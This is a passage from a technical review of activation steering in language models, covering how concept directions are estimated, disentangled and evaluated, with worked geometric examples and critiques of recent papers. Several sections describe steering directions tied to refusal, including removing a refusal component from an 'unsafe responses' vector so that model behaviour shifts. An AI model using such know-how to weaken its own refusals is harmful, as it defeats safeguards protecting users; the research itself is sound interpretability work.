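| English/French | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Masculine/feminine | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Gender, language or both | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Correlated: French or German | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Bias in Bios | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.97 |

The autoencoder beat GemmaScope on every dataset, but the results on TruthfulQA and refusal were close. The supervised probe did much better on sycophancy and refusal. On Bias in Bios, the autoencoder's score varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.21.

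Most of these datasets barely test Proposition 2. The first two and TruthfulQA each vary only one concept, so there is nothing to separate. An invertible matrix with one row and one column is just a number, and Proposition 1 already gives the right direction. The correlated dataset has two concepts, but each pair is meant to change only one, and does so apart from slips such as "headmaster" and "headmistress", which differ in gender.

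Only the third word dataset deliberately mixes concepts within a pair, and on it the autoencoder outperformed GemmaScope by 0.05. That dataset also includes pairs that isolate gender and pairs that isolate language, so it doesn't test the harder case in the worked example, where every pair changes two concepts.

The large gap on the correlated dataset also depends on the model. With Pythia-70M, a much smaller model, the autoencoder scored 0.71 and a public sparse autoencoder for that model scored 0.70. Sparse autoencoders that Joshi and colleagues trained themselves scored lower, at 0.52 to 0.55. On sycophancy, the public autoencoder scored higher, 0.49 to 0.43.

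*LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation* (2025) makes a related check on a different method, using word pairs for gender, plurality, comparatives, tense and negation. It reports an average correlation above 0.86 between the learned concept differences within a category. This test also uses clean pairs, each of which changes a single concept.

### Steering with the recovered directions

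To test steering, Joshi and colleagues compared each recovered direction with the actual difference between held-out texts that differed in one concept. Methods with a higher MCC generally also had a higher cosine similarity. The sparse shift autoencoder had its clearest advantage on the two datasets with two concepts. Its English-to-French direction also transferred from professions to household objects. On the household objects, directions from ordinary sparse autoencoders did no better than simple baselines.

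Higher MCC no longer went with better steering when Joshi and colleagues changed the size of the code. With as many entries as varying concepts, which the theorem assumes, the MCC was 0.99 on all four word datasets and 0.93 on TruthfulQA. With a larger code, the MCC fell to between 0.69 and 0.76, but the steering vectors were better on every dataset. Joshi and colleagues don't know whether the MCC fell because the larger code's entries mix more concepts or for another reason. Nobody knows how many concepts vary in real text, so their main experiments with language models use a code as wide as the representation, a setting the theorem doesn't cover.

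They also steered Gemma's generated text. Using the gender labels in Bias in Bios, they picked the decoder column whose entry correlated best with gender and added it at the last layer. They prompted the model with openings about professions it tended to associate with men, such as "The CEO of the tech startup announced". Feminine pronouns became dominant at a lower steering strength than with GemmaScope.

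Some continuations suggest that the vector promotes particular words as well as the concept. After an opening about a chief executive entering a boardroom, one steered continuation begins "sheathed her knife in the corner" and then calls the executive "he". After an opening about a physicist, another begins with "sheathe" and again continues with "he". The vector probably raised the score of the token "she", which the model then completed as a different word. Counting pronouns can't fully separate the effect on particular words from the effect on the concept.

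### Filtered collections and classes of behaviour

*Learning Interpretable Concepts* (Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) uses whole collections of data, rather than pairs, to observe concepts changing in different combinations. One collection is unfiltered, and each of the others is filtered for particular values of one or more concepts. For example, one might contain mostly formal texts and another mostly French texts about women.

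In their theory, a vector $w_i$ measures concept $i$, so the concept's value is $w_i\cdot z$. The selection is noisy, with Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$. If collection $e$ selects for the concepts in a set $S_e$, at values $b_i$, then its density $p_e$ and the unfiltered density $p$ satisfy

$$\log\frac{p_e(z)}{p(z)} = \sum_{i\in S_e}\left(-\frac{(w_i\cdot z)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{b_i\,(w_i\cdot z)}{\sigma^2}\right) + \text{constant}$$

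Only the selected concepts appear in the sum. Comparing these expressions across collections recovers the value of every concept up to order, scale and a constant shift. The measuring vectors must be linearly independent, but the map from $z$ to the data can be any differentiable function that never sends two different representations to the same observation. The result doesn't require knowing which concepts each collection selects for.

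One of the theorem's conditions is that, for any two concepts, some collection selects for the first and not the second. This is the first half of Joshi and colleagues' fourth assumption, with selection in place of change. Another condition is that the selected values vary enough, which requires at least $n+1$ filtered collections for $n$ concepts, or $n+2$ collections counting the unfiltered one. Learning five concepts would therefore typically require seven collections, even if the hidden representation had 1,000 dimensions. Rajendran and colleagues estimate that earlier approaches, which try to recover the whole representation, would need about 1,000 collections.

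The theorem lets us measure the concepts, but that is not enough for steering. If the representation has more dimensions than there are listed concepts, many different vectors change the value of one listed concept without changing the others. These vectors may affect unlisted concepts differently.

In simulations with two to four concepts, the method had an MCC of 0.86 to 0.98. For language models, Rajendran and colleagues assume that training has produced a suitable representation, and they use pairs of true and false answers. They argue that averaging the differences over a diverse set of pairs cancels everything except truthfulness, leaving a steering vector parallel to the vector that measures truthfulness. But next-token training doesn't fix the angle between these two vectors, so they may be parallel in one model and not in another that makes the same predictions.

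They also tried giving more weight to pairs that resemble the current text. On TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions, this raised the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA's accuracy from 25.7% to 29.5%, compared with 28.8% for the plain mean difference. It also disturbed the model's other predictions more. The experiment supports the weighting scheme but doesn't test the theorem about filtered collections.

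*Causal Differentiating Concepts* (Goyal, Daumé and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that needs no pairs or concept labels, only a division of the model's responses into classes. In the paper's example, a model estimates from a short biography whether the person earns a six-figure salary. The estimate is high for lawyers and low for painters, but for accountants it is higher for men than for women. This gives four classes: high-income occupations, low-income occupations, men in medium-income occupations, and women in medium-income occupations.

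The central assumption is that for each concept, there is a pair of classes that it alone separates. Changing only that concept must move at least some texts from one class to the other, and changing any other single concept must never do so. For the two medium-income classes, that concept is gender. The method learns a few coordinates that predict a text's class. It then searches each pair of classes for two texts whose coordinates differ in only one entry, which in effect finds counterfactual pairs among texts that were not paired in advance.

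Goyal and colleagues prove two results, much as Joshi and colleagues do. If the log-odds between classes are linear in the concepts, predicting the class determines the concepts up to a linear map and a constant. This requires more classes than concepts, for the same reason that a language model needs more tokens than dimensions. Searching for differences with only one nonzero entry is then supposed to leave only the order and scale of the concepts undetermined.

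The search may not recover the true coordinates when concepts vary continuously. The training objective requires only that some pair of texts differ in one entry. If two classes share a border, we may be able to find texts on either side that differ along almost any direction we choose, including an axis of a mixed coordinate system. The true coordinates would satisfy the objective, but mixed ones might too.

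The method separated the concepts in experiments. Goyal and colleagues used real biographies but simulated the classes from known values of gender and occupation, so those two concepts were guaranteed to explain the behaviour. Using activations from Llama-3.1-8B, they obtained an MCC of 0.81, compared with 0.54 for class prediction without the search and 0.51 for sparse autoencoders. They also applied the method to Llama's actual refusals, dividing prompts into three classes by the probability of refusal. They interpret the two resulting coordinates as harmfulness and topic, but had no known concepts to check them against. They leave steering for future work.

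### Taking apart an existing steering vector

In *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (September 2026), Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues applied a similar idea to the mean difference itself. They asked whether a steering vector with several effects contains separate components for them. They studied Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B at layers halfway and three-quarters of the way through each model.

Hiramatsu and colleagues use two datasets. One contrasts biomedical questions and answers with general instructions, and the other contrasts unsafe responses with safe ones. The texts don't come in pairs, so they match each activation from the first side of a dataset with the most similar activation from the second. They then train a sparse autoencoder on the differences. Its code has 16 entries, four of which are active on average.

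The decoder has no constant term, unlike the one in the sparse shift autoencoder. This matters when most differences point the same way. If every pair changed one concept by the same amount, a decoder with a constant term could reproduce every difference from the constant alone, leaving the code at zero. Without a constant, it has to build the differences from its columns.

To interpret the columns, Hiramatsu and colleagues steer the model with each one and ask another language model to describe the effect. They keep the columns that are relevant to the dataset, have a reliable effect and don't duplicate each other. For the biomedical data, these include separate directions for cell signalling, medical treatment, research findings and disease.

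They measured consistency by having a language model name the main concept that steering added to each of 128 responses and computing how similar the names were. The retained components were more consistent on average than the mean difference in seven of the eight combinations of dataset, model and layer. In the exception, the mean difference was itself almost entirely about cyberattacks.

Some of this improvement comes from the selection step. Hiramatsu and colleagues replaced the autoencoder's columns with 16 randomly chosen differences. At least one difference passed selection in seven of the eight cases, and those that passed beat the mean difference in five of the seven. The autoencoder still did better than the random differences in six of the seven, and it supplied 36 usable directions across all eight cases, compared with 13 from the random differences.

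There is also some evidence that the components affect behaviour separately. The mean difference for unsafe responses included a component associated with refusing requests, which counteracted the rest of the vector. Removing that component changed the models' behaviour as expected at the earlier layer, but had much less effect at the later one.

These components are not unique. Hiramatsu and colleagues also tried singular value decomposition, which finds orthogonal directions that account for as much of the differences as possible. Its components were more consistent than the autoencoder's in five of the eight cases, but they had different meanings. For the unsafe data at the later layer of Llama, the autoencoder produced directions for disruption, emotional manipulation, hacking and explosives. The only usable direction from singular value decomposition added the word "online".

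The number of components also depends on the size of the code. For the unsafe data at the earlier layer of Qwen, increasing the code from 16 to 128 entries raised the number of usable directions from 7 to 33 and made the concepts more specific. Hiramatsu and colleagues acknowledge that their decomposition is not unique and can change with the random starting point and the sample of texts. Matching similar activations doesn't control which concepts differ within a pair, so there is no reason to expect the differences to meet the fourth assumption.

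## What the average difference over contrastive pairs estimates

The usual steering recipe does not try to separate the concepts that change within a pair. It simply averages the differences. Suppose that the linear representation hypothesis holds at the layer where we compute the steering vector, so that $h = Ac$ there. Each difference is then $A$ times the pair's concept shift, and the mean difference over $N$ pairs is

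$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} A\,\Delta c_i = \bar s_t\,a_t + \sum_{k\neq t}\bar s_k\,a_k$$

where $t$ is the target concept, $a_k$ is the direction of concept $k$, and $\bar s_k$ is the average shift in concept $k$. The mean difference is therefore the target direction plus every off-target direction, each weighted by its average shift. If the directions are linearly independent, $v$ points along $a_t$ only when every off-target average is zero.

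Suppose the target concept and an off-target concept, such as formality, have perpendicular directions of length 1. Among 100 pairs, the target shifts by 1 in every pair, while formality shifts by 1 in 60 pairs and doesn't change in the other 40. In (target, formality) coordinates, the mean difference is $(1, 0.6)$, about 31° away from the target direction. Collecting 10,000 pairs with the same proportions gives the same vector. Changing the steering strength doesn't correct the angle either, because it scales both components equally.

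The error also depends on how far each concept moves the activation. If the formality direction were three times as long as the target, the average difference over the same pairs would be $(1, 1.8)$, which is 61° away from the target direction.

### What more pairs remove

More pairs help when the off-target shifts are random. Suppose formality shifts by +1 or −1 in each pair, with equal probability. The average shift then has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt N$. With 100 pairs, the typical error is 0.1, or about 6°, and with 10,000 pairs it is 0.01, or about 0.6°.

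Real texts differ in many ways at once, and these small errors add up. With $N$ pairs and $m$ such concepts, all at right angles to one another, the squared length of the total error averages $m/N$. For 400 concepts and 100 pairs, the error is about 2 long, so the vector is roughly 63° off.

We can estimate this random error by computing the vector twice from separate samples. If the part the two vectors share has length 1 and the random part of each has an average squared length of $\sigma^2/N$, the cosine between them is about $1/(1+\sigma^2/N)$.

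*From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov et al., 2026) measured this agreement for 1,036 pairs of opposed concepts, such as honesty and deception. For each pair, a language model wrote 1,000 stories per side in five languages and ten genres, with matching stories written from a shared setup. With 8 stories per side, independently computed vectors had cosines of 0.39 to 0.47, depending on the model. Fitting $\sigma^2$ to those values predicts cosines of 0.91 to 0.93 with 128 stories per side, which matches the measured values. Vectors from two halves of the full set agreed at 0.994 or higher.

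Such agreement shows only that little random error remains. In the formality example, two halves of a large sample would also agree almost perfectly, at $(1, 0.6)$. If the story generator wrote about honest characters in warmer prose, warmth would stay in the honesty vector at any sample size. Scherbakov and colleagues partly address this by using two generators. Vectors from one generator's stories ranked a positive story from the other generator above a negative one more than 99% of the time. This makes it less likely that the vectors reflect one generator's quirks, but they might still reflect habits that both generators share.

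The direction can also depend on which opposite a concept is contrasted with, so Scherbakov and colleagues treat a concept and its opposite as a single unit.

### What matching contributes

Like the average over word pairs, the mean difference depends only on the averages of the two sides, not on how we pair the texts. Matching therefore affects the vector only by making the two sides more alike. If the two texts in each pair are always in the same language, both sides contain equally many French texts, and language cancels exactly. If we instead draw 100 texts for each side at random from a source that is half French, the proportions of French texts on the two sides will typically differ by about 0.07. If the sides come from different sources, one 70% French and the other 10%, the proportions will differ by 0.6 on average, and larger samples won't reduce that difference.

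In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) compared matched and separately sourced data. They computed directions for three reasons a model might decline to answer: the question is ambiguous, the model lacks the knowledge, or the request is harmful. In the matched data, the two prompts share a template, such as "Who wrote the novel …?" with either a real or an invented title. In the separately sourced data, the two sides come from different collections. For example, the harmful requests come from AdvBench and the harmless ones from Alpaca.

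They computed each direction from 64 pairs, scaled it to length 1, and added it to or subtracted it from the activations of Qwen3-4B. They tested the effect on 128 further pairs for each reason. For all three reasons, the matched directions had a larger effect on how often the model declined, both when added and when subtracted. Random directions had no systematic effect.

Off-target shifts could explain the gap. When scaled to length 1, the vector $(1, 0.6)$ has a target component of only 0.86, and $(1, 3)$ has one of 0.32. But the test questions were constructed in the same way as the matched pairs, which gives the matched directions an advantage. Itai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test other kinds of data.

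The matched pairs also contain off-target changes. In one example, a tutorial on how to "pick a lock on a front door" becomes one on how to "draft a weekly meal plan". The topics vary from pair to pair and partly average out, but anything that harmful requests have in common remains in the average. The pairs also tend to change both whether the request is harmful and whether the model is about to refuse, so they may not separate those two directions.

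### Checking whether the differences are parallel

Pairing does let us check whether the individual differences are parallel, which the group averages alone can't show. In the formality example, 60 differences are $(1,1)$ and 40 are $(1,0)$. The 45° angle between the two kinds of difference shows that something besides the target is changing.

Checking whether the differences are parallel can mislead in both directions. If formality shifts by 1 in all 100 pairs, every difference is $(1,1)$, so the differences are parallel but 45° from the target direction, $(1,0)$. If instead the answer letter changes from A to B in half the pairs and from B to A in the other half, the differences are $(1,2)$ and $(1,-2)$. Each is 63° from the target direction, but their average is $(1,0)$.

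In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) studied both the differences and their averages. They used the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model and 36 multiple-choice datasets about a model's behaviour and personality. For each dataset, they wrote the training prompts in seven ways, varying whether they included an instruction, five worked examples and the answer. They trained each vector on 250 samples and tested it on 500 others.

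With 200 to 500 samples, vectors from the same type of prompt had cosines above 0.99 with each other. Vectors from different types of prompt had cosines between 0.07 and 0.86, even though the underlying questions were the same. A cosine of 0.07 means that two vectors are about 86° apart, so if the behaviour has a single direction at that layer, at least one of the two is about 43° or more away from it.

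Some of the disagreement may come from where Braun and colleagues recorded the activations. They used the answer's position when the prompt included the answer, and the position just before it otherwise. But position can't explain all of the disagreement, because the cosines went as low as 0.25 among prompts that included the answer and ranged from 0.32 to 0.44 among those that did not.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026), a master's thesis that extends this work, shows that more parallel differences do not necessarily produce a vector that steers better. When the prompts contained an instruction but no answer, vectors from just 10 pairs had cosines above 0.95 with the full-data vector for most datasets. With the answer alone, most datasets needed about 150 pairs to reach that level. Yet no type of prompt steered clearly better than the others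 on average. An obvious reason for the faster convergence with instructions is that every positive prompt in a dataset contains the same instruction and every negative prompt contains its opposite, so any difference in wording between the two instructions enters every pair.

Parallel differences did help predict which datasets would steer well. When Braun and colleagues used the standard prompts with an appended answer, datasets whose differences aligned more closely with their mean had larger steering effects and fewer test samples that moved the wrong way. About a third of all samples moved the wrong way, ranging from 3% to 50% by dataset. Braun and colleagues conclude that steering is unreliable when no coherent direction represents the behaviour. The poor steering on datasets with scattered differences makes this explanation more plausible, though scattered differences alone would not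 establish it, as the answer letters show. Biases in the data may also contribute. Tan, Chanin and Lynch (2024) had already found in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* that spurious biases substantially affect how well steering works on each input for some concepts.

A more direct check is to measure off-target properties in the texts themselves. *One Concept at a Time* (Sood, 2025), which reports no experiments, proposes measuring how length, sentiment and topic change within each pair, then testing whether those changes correlate with the pair's position along the estimated direction. This test would miss a constant shift. If every positive text is exactly ten words longer than its partner, the change in length doesn't vary, so it can't correlate with anything. The average change is worth checking too, because $v$ depends on it.

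### Principal components and linear probes

Sood estimates the direction with principal components instead of the mean. The first principal component of the differences is the unit vector $u$ that maximises the average of $(u\cdot\Delta h_i)^2$. Sood assumes that incidental changes average out across pairs. This is enough for the mean difference but not for the first component, because positive and negative changes don't cancel when squared. The first component excludes incidental changes only if they are also smaller than the target change.

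Another option is to ignore the pairing and fit a linear probe to the two groups of activations. One common probe, linear discriminant analysis, has a simple formula:

$$w \propto \Sigma_W^{-1}\,v$$

Here $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance of the activations within each group, averaged over the two groups. Unless $\Sigma_W$ is a multiple of the identity, the probe's direction can differ from that of the mean difference.

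The table shows how far each estimate is from the target direction in four cases. The target shifts by 1 in every pair, the two directions are at right angles and have length 1, and each concept has an average variance of 1 within the two groups.

| Off-target shift in each pair | Correlation of the two concepts within groups | Mean difference | First principal component | Linear discriminant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
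| 1 in 60% of pairs, 0 in the rest | 0 | 31° | 36° | 31° |
| +2 in half, −2 in the other half | 0 | 0° | 90° | 0° |
| 0 in every pair | 0.6 | 0° | 0° | 31° |
| 0.6 in every pair | 0.6 | 31° | 31° | 0° |

In the second case, which matches the answer-letter example, the first principal component is the letter direction and contains none of the target. Many implementations subtract the average before computing principal components. In the first case, this removes the target shift, which is the same in every pair, and leaves only the variation in formality, so the first component contains none of the target there either.

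The first principal component can also be closer to the target direction than the mean difference is. Suppose the target concept shifts by 0 in half the pairs and by 2 in the other half, while the off-target concept shifts by 0.6 in all of them. The component is then 18° from the target direction, and the mean difference is 31° from it.

In the third case, the probe is $(1, -0.6)$. Texts with more of the target concept also tend to have more of the off-target one, so subtracting some of the off-target reading cancels part of the scatter and separates the groups better. In the fourth case, the same subtraction happens to remove the systematic shift exactly. The removal is exact only because the off-target concept varies with the target in the same proportion within the groups as between them, which we can't check without labels for the off-target concept.

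Braun compared the mean difference with two kinds of probe on the 36 datasets. On datasets that steered poorly, the two groups of activations overlapped along the mean difference but hardly at all along the probe directions. This doesn't show that the probes found better concept directions, because Braun fitted each probe to 1,000 activations and then projected the same activations onto its direction. In 4,096 dimensions, a probe can separate almost any 1,000 points, however they are labeled.

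### A worst-case guarantee for the mean difference

There is still a good argument for editing along the mean difference when we don't know how the model represents a concept. Nora Belrose made it in a post for EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. Suppose that the model reads the concept from its activations with an unknown linear function, $\beta\cdot h + \alpha$. Our labels may contain mistakes, and the model's concept may differ somewhat from ours. Belrose assumes only that the model's function predicts our labels better than any constant does. It follows that

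$$\beta\cdot v > 0$$

where $v$ is the difference between the two group means.

To see why, suppose that $\beta\cdot v$ is zero or negative. The function's average output is then no higher on the positive texts than on the negative ones. The theorem uses a convex loss, so the loss at an average of several outputs is at most the average of their losses. Replacing each output with its group's average therefore can't make the predictions worse on average. Replacing both group averages with the overall average can't make them worse either, because this raises the outputs for positive texts and lowers those for negative texts, or leaves both unchanged. The resulting constant predicts the labels at least as well as the model's function, which contradicts the assumption.

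Adding $v$ to an activation therefore moves the model's reading in the intended direction, whichever of the allowed functions the model uses. Belrose also proved the converse, that any $\beta$ with $\beta\cdot v > 0$ satisfies the assumption after suitable rescaling and shifting. For every direction other than $v$, at least one of these functions would therefore move the wrong way, which makes the mean difference the best choice in the worst case.

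The guarantee covers the sign of the effect but not its size. If $\beta$ is almost perpendicular to $v$, adding $v$ will barely change the reading.

The theorem doesn't rule out side effects either. With $v = (1, 0.6)$, adding $v$ raises a reading of the target by 1 and a reading of formality by 0.6. Formality predicts the labels better than a constant would, so the theorem guarantees that its reading rises too. Because the mean difference moves all of these correlated concepts, it is a safe choice when we don't know which of them the model uses, but it doesn't isolate any of them. The theorem also doesn't cover what later layers do with the edited activation.

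### A steering vector that changed the label

When a model fails by always giving the same answer, it is hard to separate correcting the failure from changing the answer. Yuan and Vlachos (2026) studied such a case in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*. They asked Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct whether one sentence entails or contradicts another, and it answered "entailment" almost every time. The model correctly infers from "Alice is a friend of Bob" that Bob is a friend of Alice, but it also infers from "Alice is married to Bob" that Alice is married to Alice.

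Yuan and Vlachos subtracted the average activation for failures from the average for successes to get a vector. On contradiction items, the model succeeds by writing "contradiction" and fails by writing "entailment", so the vector captures the label along with any improvement in reasoning. When they applied the vector only to contradiction items, accuracy reached 100%. When they applied it to 500 entailment items, accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%, and all 298 errors were answers of "contradiction".

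Using the first principal component instead gave 44.2%, so changing the estimator did not solve the problem. A vector built from the model's failures on a subset of MNLI, a standard dataset of naturally written sentences, reduced accuracy on that subset from at least 95% to 35.4%. Adding the original vector only where the model writes its label reproduced the full gain on contradictions, but adding it only during the preceding reasoning produced no gain.

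Together, these results are strong evidence that the vector mainly promoted a label, but the paper leaves some details unclear. An appendix describes the successes as 100 contradiction items with worked examples in the prompt, and the failures as 100 contradiction items from the ordinary runs, so the groups would also differ systematically in whether the prompt contained examples. Elsewhere, the paper describes the successes as almost all entailment items and the failures as almost all contradiction items. In that case, the model would have written "entailment" in both groups, and the label could not explain the vector. The 40.4% accuracy is for a steering strength of 1.5, and the results for weaker steering are inconsistent. The text reports that no strength fixes contradictions without harming entailments, but a table lists perfect accuracy on the original task at strengths from 0.25 to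 1.

As a control, Yuan and Vlachos shuffled the success and failure labels, but the resulting vector still turned every answer on a set of contradiction items into "contradiction". Sampling error is a more likely cause than the one they give, the link between success and label, because random shuffling breaks that link on average. Sampling error tends to be largest in the directions where activations vary most. Scaling the vector to a fixed length would magnify even a small error, and the vector's sign would be random.

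Yuan and Vlachos suggest balancing successes and failures across the two labels so that the label cancels out, but they did not test this. Balancing them would be difficult with this model because it almost never fails on entailment items.

### Using other concepts to remove off-target shifts

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, October 2026) proposes a correction that doesn't need labels for the off-target concepts. The correction uses texts about other concepts to find directions that are not specific to the target.

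Their method starts with one class of texts per concept. Let $\mu_c$ be the average activation for class $c$, and $\mu_G$ the average of all the class averages. The uncorrected vector is $\delta = \mu_t - \mu_G$. For each class, the matrix $S_c$ is the average of $(h-\mu_G)(h-\mu_G)^\top$, which records how far the class's activations lie from $\mu_G$ in each direction. The method then computes

$$K = S_t - r\,\bar S$$

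where $\bar S$ is the average of $S_c$ over the other classes and $r$ sets how heavily to penalise their variation. The leading eigenvectors of $K$ are directions in which the target's texts lie far from $\mu_G$ and the other texts do not. Projecting $\delta$ onto the space they span gives the steering vector.

In the formality example, suppose all the target texts are at $(1, 0.6)$ relative to $\mu_G$, while the other classes vary only in formality, with a mean square of 2. With $r=1$ and one eigenvector, the method returns a multiple of $(1, 0.22)$, which reduces the error from 31° to 12°. If the other classes don't vary in either concept, $K$ contains no information about what to remove, and the error stays at 31°. If they vary only in the target concept, again with a mean square of 2, the method removes much of the target concept and the error grows to 69°.

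Xenos and colleagues tested the method with a known contaminant, the topic of the instructions. They took ten concepts from the steering benchmark AxBench, grouped the instructions into five topics, and built a training set in which about 90% of the examples came from one topic. The uncorrected vector had a cosine of 0.849 with that topic's direction, compared with 0.071 for the corrected vector. Relative to balanced data, the skew reduced the uncorrected vector's steering score by 46%, from 0.565 to 0.306. The corrected vector's score fell by 12%, to 0.543. Removing the known topic direction by hand gave a score of 0.583.

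The method scored higher than six other steering methods in all 12 combinations of three models and four benchmarks. On AxBench, whose scores run from 0 to 2, it beat the plain mean difference by 0.36 to 0.47, but asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than either. These results depend partly on choosing $r$ and the number of eigenvectors separately for each concept. With the same settings throughout, the method beat the other six in 10 of the 12 combinations.

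The planted topic is the most informative of these tests for finding concept directions, because Xenos and colleagues knew what the vector should not contain, whereas in the benchmark comparisons judges scored only the generated text. Scores on AxBench also depended on the number of additional concepts. They improved with 5 to 10, peaked at 20, and fell at 50. Xenos and colleagues suggest that a larger pool may bring in noise or concepts correlated with the target.

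## Why successful steering does not single out one direction

Experiments that score only the generated text can't distinguish between two vectors that lead the model to write similar text. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) argues that this problem affects every steering vector, because infinitely many vectors pointing in other directions have the same effect.

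### Adding a vector that the output ignores

Let $F$ be the function that the remaining layers compute, from the activation $h$ to one score per token. If the steering is weak enough, the output changes roughly in proportion to the strength $\alpha$:

$$F(h+\alpha v) \approx F(h) + \alpha J v$$

Here $J$ is the Jacobian, a matrix with a row for each token and a column for each dimension of the activation. Each entry is the rate at which one score changes as we move along one coordinate. Now take any non-zero vector $v_0$ in the null space of $J$, which means that $Jv_0 = 0$. For any number $\beta$,

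$$J(v+\beta v_0) = Jv + \beta Jv_0 = Jv$$

so $v$ and $v+\beta v_0$ have the same effect on the output. Unless $v$ is itself a multiple of $v_0$, each value of $\beta$ gives a different direction, and there are infinitely many values to choose from.

Suppose the output has two scores and $J$ has rows $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$. The third coordinate then has no effect on the output. The vectors $(1,0,1)$ and $(1,0,-1)$ both raise the first score by 1 and leave the second unchanged, even though they are at right angles.

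Venkatesh and Kurapath give a second argument, based on multiplying the activations by an invertible matrix and changing the next layer's weights to compensate. Like the softmax symmetry, this relates a model to a rewritten version of itself, so it doesn't give a fixed model any additional steering vectors.

### Whether all prompts share a null space

The proof is correct for one prompt and weak steering. But Venkatesh and Kurapath define two vectors as equivalent only if they produce the same output for every prompt and every steering strength, a much stricter condition.

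We can see the difference by making the three-dimensional example slightly nonlinear. Let the two scores be $h_1$ and $h_2 + h_3^2$. For a prompt with $h_3 = 0$, the Jacobian is the same as before, so $(0,0,1)$ is in its null space. But if we steer with $(1,0,1)$ instead of $(1,0,0)$ at strength $\alpha$, the second score rises by $\alpha^2$, which is 0.01 when $\alpha = 0.1$ and 4 when $\alpha = 2$.

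For another prompt, with $h_3 = \tfrac12$, the second row of the Jacobian becomes $(0,1,1)$, and the null space becomes the line through $(0,-1,1)$. The null spaces for the two prompts share no direction.

Real models behave similarly. They typically rescale the last layer's activation to a standard length before scoring the tokens, so lengthening it has no effect on the output. The activation's own direction is therefore in the null space, and that direction differs from prompt to prompt.

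Venkatesh and Kurapath recognise that the prompts must share a null space, but they assume that they do instead of measuring it. They put the effective rank, roughly the number of directions that matter, at 57 for Llama-3.1-8B and 139 for Qwen2.5-3B. Llama has 4,096 dimensions, so a rank of 57 would leave 4,039 in the null space. But if each prompt had its own 57 directions that mattered, all independent of the other prompts' directions, 72 prompts would be enough to use up all 4,096 dimensions. Qwen has 2,048 dimensions, so 15 prompts would be enough.

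Venkatesh and Kurapath calculated the ranks from the activations on 200 prompts, not from the Jacobian. The ranks therefore describe how those activations vary, but the output could still be very sensitive to a direction in which they don't vary. Also, 200 vectors can't span more than 200 dimensions, so this method would have given a low rank for any model.

*Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) defines a more suitable quantity, based on the matrix

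$$\Sigma = \mathbb E_x\big[J(x)^\top J(x)\big]$$

For any vector $v$, the number $v^\top\Sigma v$ is the average squared length of $J(x)v$ over prompts. It is zero only if $J(x)v$ is zero for essentially every prompt, so the null space of $\Sigma$ is the shared null space needed for the argument.

Measurements of Jacobians suggest that models are much more sensitive to some directions than to others. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) studied how a small change at one layer of Llama 3.1 8B affects the activation after the last layer. The effective rank of this map was about 436 across the last layer alone and 6.7 across the full depth. In another model, OLMo, the full-depth effective rank fell from about 326 before training to about 42 late in training, so the model learns this concentration.

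But a low effective rank doesn't imply a null space. The measure weights each direction by the square of its effect. If one direction in a 4,096-dimensional space has an effect of 100 and each of the others has an effect of 1, the effective rank is only about 20, although every direction changes the output. These results make it plausible that we can add many vectors to a steering vector with little effect, if they are not too long. The results don't show that the effect is zero, or that the same vectors would have little effect for every prompt.

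### The experiments with orthogonal vectors

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested their conclusion on the instruction-tuned versions of the same two models. For each of five traits (formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness), they computed a mean difference $v$ from 50 contrastive pairs. In one pair, the first prompt asked for a professional email about quarterly performance and the second for a text to a friend about how the quarter went. They then chose random vectors at right angles to $v$, steered with and without them, and scored the generated text for the trait.

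Adding a random orthogonal vector made little difference to the scores. Most values of Cohen's $d$, the difference between the two average scores divided by the standard deviation, were below 0.2, a common threshold for a small effect.

However, the added vectors may have been very short compared with $v$. They had length 1, while $v$ kept its original length, which the paper doesn't report. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026), which studies moral reasoning in language models, gives a typical activation length of about 50 at layer 10 of models stored at 16-bit precision. Adding a vector of length 1 would turn $v$ by 45° if $v$ had length 1, but by only 6° if it had length 10. At 6°, we would expect nearly the same text whether or not a null space exists.

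In any steering experiment, the length of the added vector relative to the activations matters. In *Rule vs. Consequence*, a steering strength of 60 in a compressed version of Qwen was equivalent, relative to activation length, to a strength of 2 in Llama. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) therefore scales every direction to length 1 and sets the strength as a fraction of the activation's length.

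Venkatesh and Kurapath did match the lengths in a separate test, which measured the change in the token scores directly. For formality in Qwen, the orthogonal vectors changed the scores by 40.9, compared with 43.7 for the steering vector. A vector in the null space would have changed them by about zero. Some of the change could be a shift common to all tokens, which the softmax cancels, but there is no obvious reason why such a shift would account for most of the change.

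A rank of 139 would also predict a smaller change from a random vector than the one observed. If Qwen's output depended equally on 139 of its 2,048 dimensions and on nothing else, a random vector would typically have $\sqrt{139/2048}$, or about 26%, of the effect of an equally long vector that lay entirely within those dimensions. That would be a change of about 11. The random vector's actual change was nearly four times as large, so either more than 139 dimensions affect the output or much of the steering vector also lies outside the dimensions that do.

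According to the paper, the random vector's effect on the output is diffuse, so it doesn't push the trait in a consistent direction. This explanation is plausible, but it means that the output changes while the trait score stays about the same, which is a different claim from the one in the proof.

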